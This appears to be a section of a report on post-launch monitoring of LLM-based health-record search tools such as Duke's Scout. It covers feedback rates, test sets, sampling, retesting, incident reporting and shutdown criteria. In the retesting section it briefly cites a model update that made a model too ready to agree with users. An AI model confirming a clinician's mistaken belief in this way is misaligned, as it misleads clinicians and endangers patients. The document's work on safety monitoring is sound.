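Duke opened Scout to physicians and advanced practice providers across its health system on 9 July 2026. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,768 new users in the next four weeks, about twice as many as in the previous ten months. By then, Duke's staff had repaired two faults that went unnoticed in the trial. Hospitals should expect more faults as use grows and can't rely on users to report them.

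### Why complaints are not enough

Few clinicians rate the answers they get. Roughly 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any feedback, and Duke's pilot users rated 277 of 6,641 answers (4.2%). At Saint-Luc, physicians in the pilot rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), but after the hospital-wide launch the share fell below 1%. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and behaved differently because they were in a study. They add that clinicians on busy wards have little time and that each extra click or text box reduces responses.

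The ratings that clinicians do submit can be hard to interpret. Three of the six ratings labeled "omission" in the Saint-Luc pilot had no comment, so the team couldn't tell what was missing. One physician rated an answer positively but commented that it had not accurately reproduced the details of an eye operation.

Ratings would reveal few of the serious errors. In the previous section's hypothetical hospital, clinicians received 20 seriously wrong answers about anticoagulants a week and caught 16. If they reported 5% of the errors they caught, the hospital would hear of less than one a week, and if they reported 1%, about one every six weeks. Clinicians may report serious errors more readily than this, but they would not report the four wrong answers they believed.

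*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) concludes that complaints and reports of serious events are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor an AI tool after launch. It compares this monitoring to hospitals' ongoing reviews of their clinicians' work. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for such monitoring.

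### A monitoring routine

The easiest checks to run don't need a clinician. Software can count errors, timeouts and the kinds of data that reached the model, as Stanford's dashboards do for ChatEHR. It should count failures separately for each kind of data, because the total can look normal while every request for medication data fails. It should also track the slowest answers. Half of Scout's answers took less than 40 seconds, but one in ten took more than two and a half minutes.

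In May 2026, testers found one of Duke's two faults in this part of the system. A sub-program could fail after it had started to return evidence. Scout checked for evidence only once, when the sub-program finished, so in rare cases it could have written an unsupported answer. Engineers moved the check to just before Scout writes the answer and added two tests that run before every release.

The next check is to rerun a fixed set of cases whose answers clinicians have already judged. For each automation, Stanford stores the patient's identifier, the data, the instructions and the correct answer. Shah and colleagues rerun the cases whenever a model is due for an update or retirement. They also periodically extract some of the same patients' data again and compare it with the stored copy. Together, the two tests help locate a fault. If the answer changes while the data stay the same, the likely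 cause is the model or its instructions. If the new extract lacks a document that the stored copy contains, the cause is the connection or the record. Duke adds newly judged cases to its set, and hospitals should also add every confirmed error to theirs.

A fixed set of test questions doesn't include new kinds of questions, so clinicians also need to read a random sample of real answers. Suppose they check 100 answers a week, and the rate of serious errors rises from 1% to 3%. If the hospital investigates whenever it finds four or more errors in a week, it has about a 35% chance of noticing the rise in any one week. If it combines the results from four weeks and investigates at nine or more errors in 400 answers, the chance rises to about 85%, with a 2% chance of a false alarm. Sampling can detect a lasting decline, but it will usually miss a fault that lasts one night.

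The busiest fifth of Scout's users submitted 59% of its tasks, so a simple random sample of answers would mostly reflect how they work. The hospital should also sample some answers from occasional users and from each ward.

Stanford ran its judge model on the summaries in a 10% sample of ChatEHR's conversations. As in testing before launch, a judge should only select answers for clinicians to review, because most of the flags in Duke's small audit were false alarms. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer a judge from a different model family, which may be less likely to make the same mistakes as the tool.

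Ordinary code can check every answer about anticoagulants against the dose log the next morning. By then, nurses will probably have logged the previous evening's injections, so the check can also find answers that matched the record when the doctor asked but were wrong because a dose had not yet been logged.

Someone also has to look for questions outside the permitted uses. Duke does not intend Scout to diagnose or recommend treatment, but 567 of the pilot's 6,641 questions (8.5%) involved clinical reasoning or decision support. Yeh and colleagues later had a model sort 46,485 different requests by purpose, using only the text of each request. A clinician should check some of the labels in such a classification, because at Stanford two clinicians agreed with a model's labels for medical tasks 73.5% of the time on average.

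*MATRI* (2026) describes a weekly review of a maternal-health chatbot. The procedure is useful here even though the chatbot is not a record query tool. Reviewers remove duplicates and greetings, then look for missed emergencies, calculation errors and retrieval problems. They record recurring patterns with examples and recommended changes. They use the review to find faults, not to estimate an error rate.

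Saved prompts need checking too, because a flaw in one can affect many patients. About 45% of Scout's tasks used a saved prompt or one that a user had repeated for several patients. At Duke, anyone can save a prompt for personal use. Before up to five people can share it, more than 85% of its answers must pass for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patients. For up to about 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs. These thresholds are modest, since a prompt that passes all five cases could still have a true failure rate of up to 45%, and one that passes all 30 could have a rate of up to about 10%. Of the 752 saved prompts in use, two had approval for the whole health system.

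### What automated searches have caught

Researchers had used software to look for health IT problems before language models arrived. *Using automated methods to detect safety problems with health information technology* (2023) reviewed 45 studies published between 2010 and mid-2021, of which 27 looked mainly for mistakes in using EHRs and ordering systems. Some methods looked for unusual laboratory results, prescriptions or patient records, while others detected hardware and software faults, unauthorized access, or decision-support software that had malfunctioned.

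The review argues for monitoring clinical data as well as servers and programs, because many failures arise between components that each appear to work. It also notes that clinicians' reports often arrive well after the event. Another review, *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (2023), concluded that automated searches find wrong-patient orders that would otherwise go unnoticed.

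A hospital could detect faults in its query tool by tracking how often it gives a particular answer. Suppose 24 of 40 answers about anticoagulants report no recent dose on a normal evening. If 39 of 40 do so one evening, the connection to the dose log has probably stalled, even if the server shows no error. The software could alert the engineer on duty within hours. This method would not detect a fault that affects only one rarely used drug, because the total would hardly change.

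None of the 45 studies could have covered the query tools described here. The review called for more research on how well such methods work in real settings. Sittig et al. (2018) had already listed real-time automated surveillance among the challenges for health IT safety.

### Retesting after every change

A tool that passes every test before launch can still fail after an update. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, warn that users of a chat window often can't see which version they are using. They cite an update to a model's standing instructions that made it too ready to agree with users. In a query tool, a similar change could make the model more likely to confirm a doctor's mistaken belief that a patient takes no blood thinner.

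The best measurements of successive versions come from a tool that drafts notes from recorded consultations. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions on the same 823 cases. The median score stayed around 84% through three rounds of changes to instructions and software design, then rose to about 95% when the team updated the underlying models. A model change with an effect this large could also make a tool worse. Each round of testing cost about $3,600 in computing, and clinicians had spent 919 hours creating and checking the scoring criteria. Most of that work is reusable, so retesting takes far less work than the first test.

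Changes made for reasons other than safety can also affect it. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out Scout's option to search a patient's entire history in favor of a two-year window, partly to reduce costs. Users can still enter earlier dates, but those who don't could miss a drug reaction that appears only in a five-year-old note.

The other fault at Duke was that the model sometimes misread dose descriptions in notes and added up the doses incorrectly. Clinicians noticed this while evaluating a discharge-summary task, before any affected text entered a chart. The team told the model to copy medication information word for word and never calculate doses, and later applied the rule to all of Scout. That should prevent the error, but a fix can cause new problems, so the hospital also needs to test how the tool now responds when a doctor asks for a patient's total daily dose.

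*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls for new evaluations after changes to the model, the tools it uses, policies or the environment. For a record query tool, this could mean:

| Change | What might break | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Omissions, false "no" answers, database queries | The full fixed set, including dangerous and unanswerable questions |
| New standing instructions | Answers to questions unrelated to the change | The full fixed set |
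| EHR upgrade | Data types, patient lookup, access permissions | Synthetic patients, then fresh extracts from the live system |
| Altered code list or new drug on the ward | Population queries and searches for a class of drugs | Query templates with known row counts, and the drug list against pharmacy stock |
| New default dates or data sources | Old allergies, operations and implants | Long charts with the key fact in an early note |
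| New judge model | The measured error rate, even if the tool is unchanged | Claims that clinicians have already judged |

Saint-Luc first tests a new model on medical exam questions and its own standard tasks. A group of physicians then uses it for a fixed period before the hospital releases or rejects it. Their trial can reveal practical problems, but a small group is unlikely to encounter rare errors, and exam questions don't test retrieval from a chart.

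The hospital should be able to return to the previous version if a retest fails. With a purchased tool, this depends on the vendor, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes and keep the old version available until the hospital has tested the new one.

### An incident report for a query tool

An error report has to contain enough detail for another person to reproduce the error. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose recording the software version, the input, the output, the user's response, the effect on care and, where possible, the number of uses. The example below applies their approach to an invented near miss.

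| Field | Example | Completed by |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Has this patient had an anticoagulant in the last 48 hours?" | Software |
| Patient context | Adult inpatient awaiting a lumbar puncture | Clinician |
| Data retrieved | Notes and current prescriptions; the request for the dose log timed out | Software |
| Answer | "No anticoagulant in the last 48 hours", with two links and no warning | Software |
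| Software version | Version and date of the model, instructions, data connection and drug list | Software |
| What the clinician did | Opened neither link and prepared the patient; a nurse remembered the injection | Clinician |
| Outcome | Near miss; the team postponed the procedure | Clinician |
| Number of uses | 64 questions about anticoagulants since the dose log last responded | Safety team |

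If the software fills in most of the form, the clinician needs to complete only three fields. Duke added structured error reporting inside Scout because informal channels were too slow for sorting problems as use grew. Scout's logs also let staff identify other users a fault may have affected. In the example, the safety team should contact everyone who asked one of the 64 questions, starting with those whose patients were about to have a procedure.

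Usage counts, which MAUDE lacks, let the hospital compare versions. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that Duke did not compile a complete series of incidents, so its detailed usage figures aren't enough to calculate an incident rate for Scout.

### Where to send it

Every report should go into the hospital's incident system and to the owner of the relevant row in the hazard log. The vendor should receive a copy without the patient's identity, because other hospitals may have the same fault. The contract should also allow the hospital to warn other hospitals directly.

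In the United States, the hospital can also report to a patient safety organization, a body that collects and analyzes reports from many providers. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally prevents lawyers from obtaining the material a hospital prepares for such an organization or using it in a malpractice case. This protection does not cover the patient's chart and probably does not cover the tool's routine logs. A patient can still sue a clinician over an injury. The act also forbids the hospital to penalize an employee for reporting in good faith.

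If the tool is a medical device, a US hospital must report related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. A voluntary report to the FDA is sensible when a tool's legal status is unclear. Federal law generally keeps a hospital's required device reports out of private lawsuits unless the reporter knew they were false. In England, staff can report safety incidents through the NHS's Learn from Patient Safety Events service and device problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

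### Restricting the tool or switching it off

Staff should agree on the criteria for switching the tool off before launch, because a long argument during an incident leaves clinicians using a faulty tool. Besides restricting use, the responses that Sebin and Karaman Sebin list include returning to an earlier version, suspending the tool and withdrawing it. These could work as follows:

| Finding | Immediate response | Condition for return |
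|---|---|---|
| An answer about the wrong patient with no warning | Switch off the whole tool | Engineers repair the lookup and repeat its tests |
| The dose log stops responding | Software blocks answers that depend on it | Fresh data match the live log |
| A new version does worse on dangerous questions | Return to the previous version | The new version passes the full fixed set |
| A population query drops patients | Withdraw that query and recheck recent lists | An analyst corrects and tests it |
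| Serious harm that the tool may have caused | Suspend the relevant use, or the whole tool if the cause is unclear | The safety officer approves the investigation's findings |

The senior nurse or engineer on duty should be able to switch the tool off without a committee's approval, because at night they may have only one worrying report to act on. The clinical safety officer and the person responsible for the failed control should both have to agree before it is turned back on.

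Unnecessary shutdowns also carry a risk, because clinicians miss facts when they search by hand. If a hospital knows how far a fault extends, it should therefore switch off only the affected function. It should display a notice where clinicians type their questions and contact those who may already have acted on a wrong answer.

A hospital may also have to withdraw a tool that works well. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for safe removal that also covers the loss of technical support, for example if the supplier goes out of business. The hospital would need to keep the logs for later investigations and replace any automated lists that wards depended on.

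### Working without the tool

Each ward should have a short guide to finding allergies, the dose log, the latest results and outside records on the ordinary screens when the query tool is down. Analysts can keep tested database queries available as standard reports, so that a pharmacist can still get the warfarin list without a language model. If the whole EHR is down, the hospital's existing downtime procedures apply.

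After a year or two of using the tool, staff may find it harder to search records by hand. Moëll and Sand Aronsson describe a hypothetical physician who relies on a language model for nearly all documentation and later struggles to organize an unusual case without it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin list this loss of skill among the long-term effects of AI that researchers have barely measured.

A hospital can check whether clinicians are getting worse at searching records manually by repeating the manual search test from before launch. Suppose clinicians got 6 of 200 anticoagulant questions wrong in the first test. A rise to 12 a year later could be chance, but 20 would be strong evidence that manual searching had become less accurate. The repeat test should use charts of similar difficulty and allow the same time.

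Regular practice could help clinicians keep their skill at reviewing charts by hand. Each ward could repeat the pilot's shift without the tool every few months, with extra staff available, and trainees could review some charts themselves before seeing the tool's summary. Comparing their own review with the summary would also let them practise spotting what a summary leaves out.
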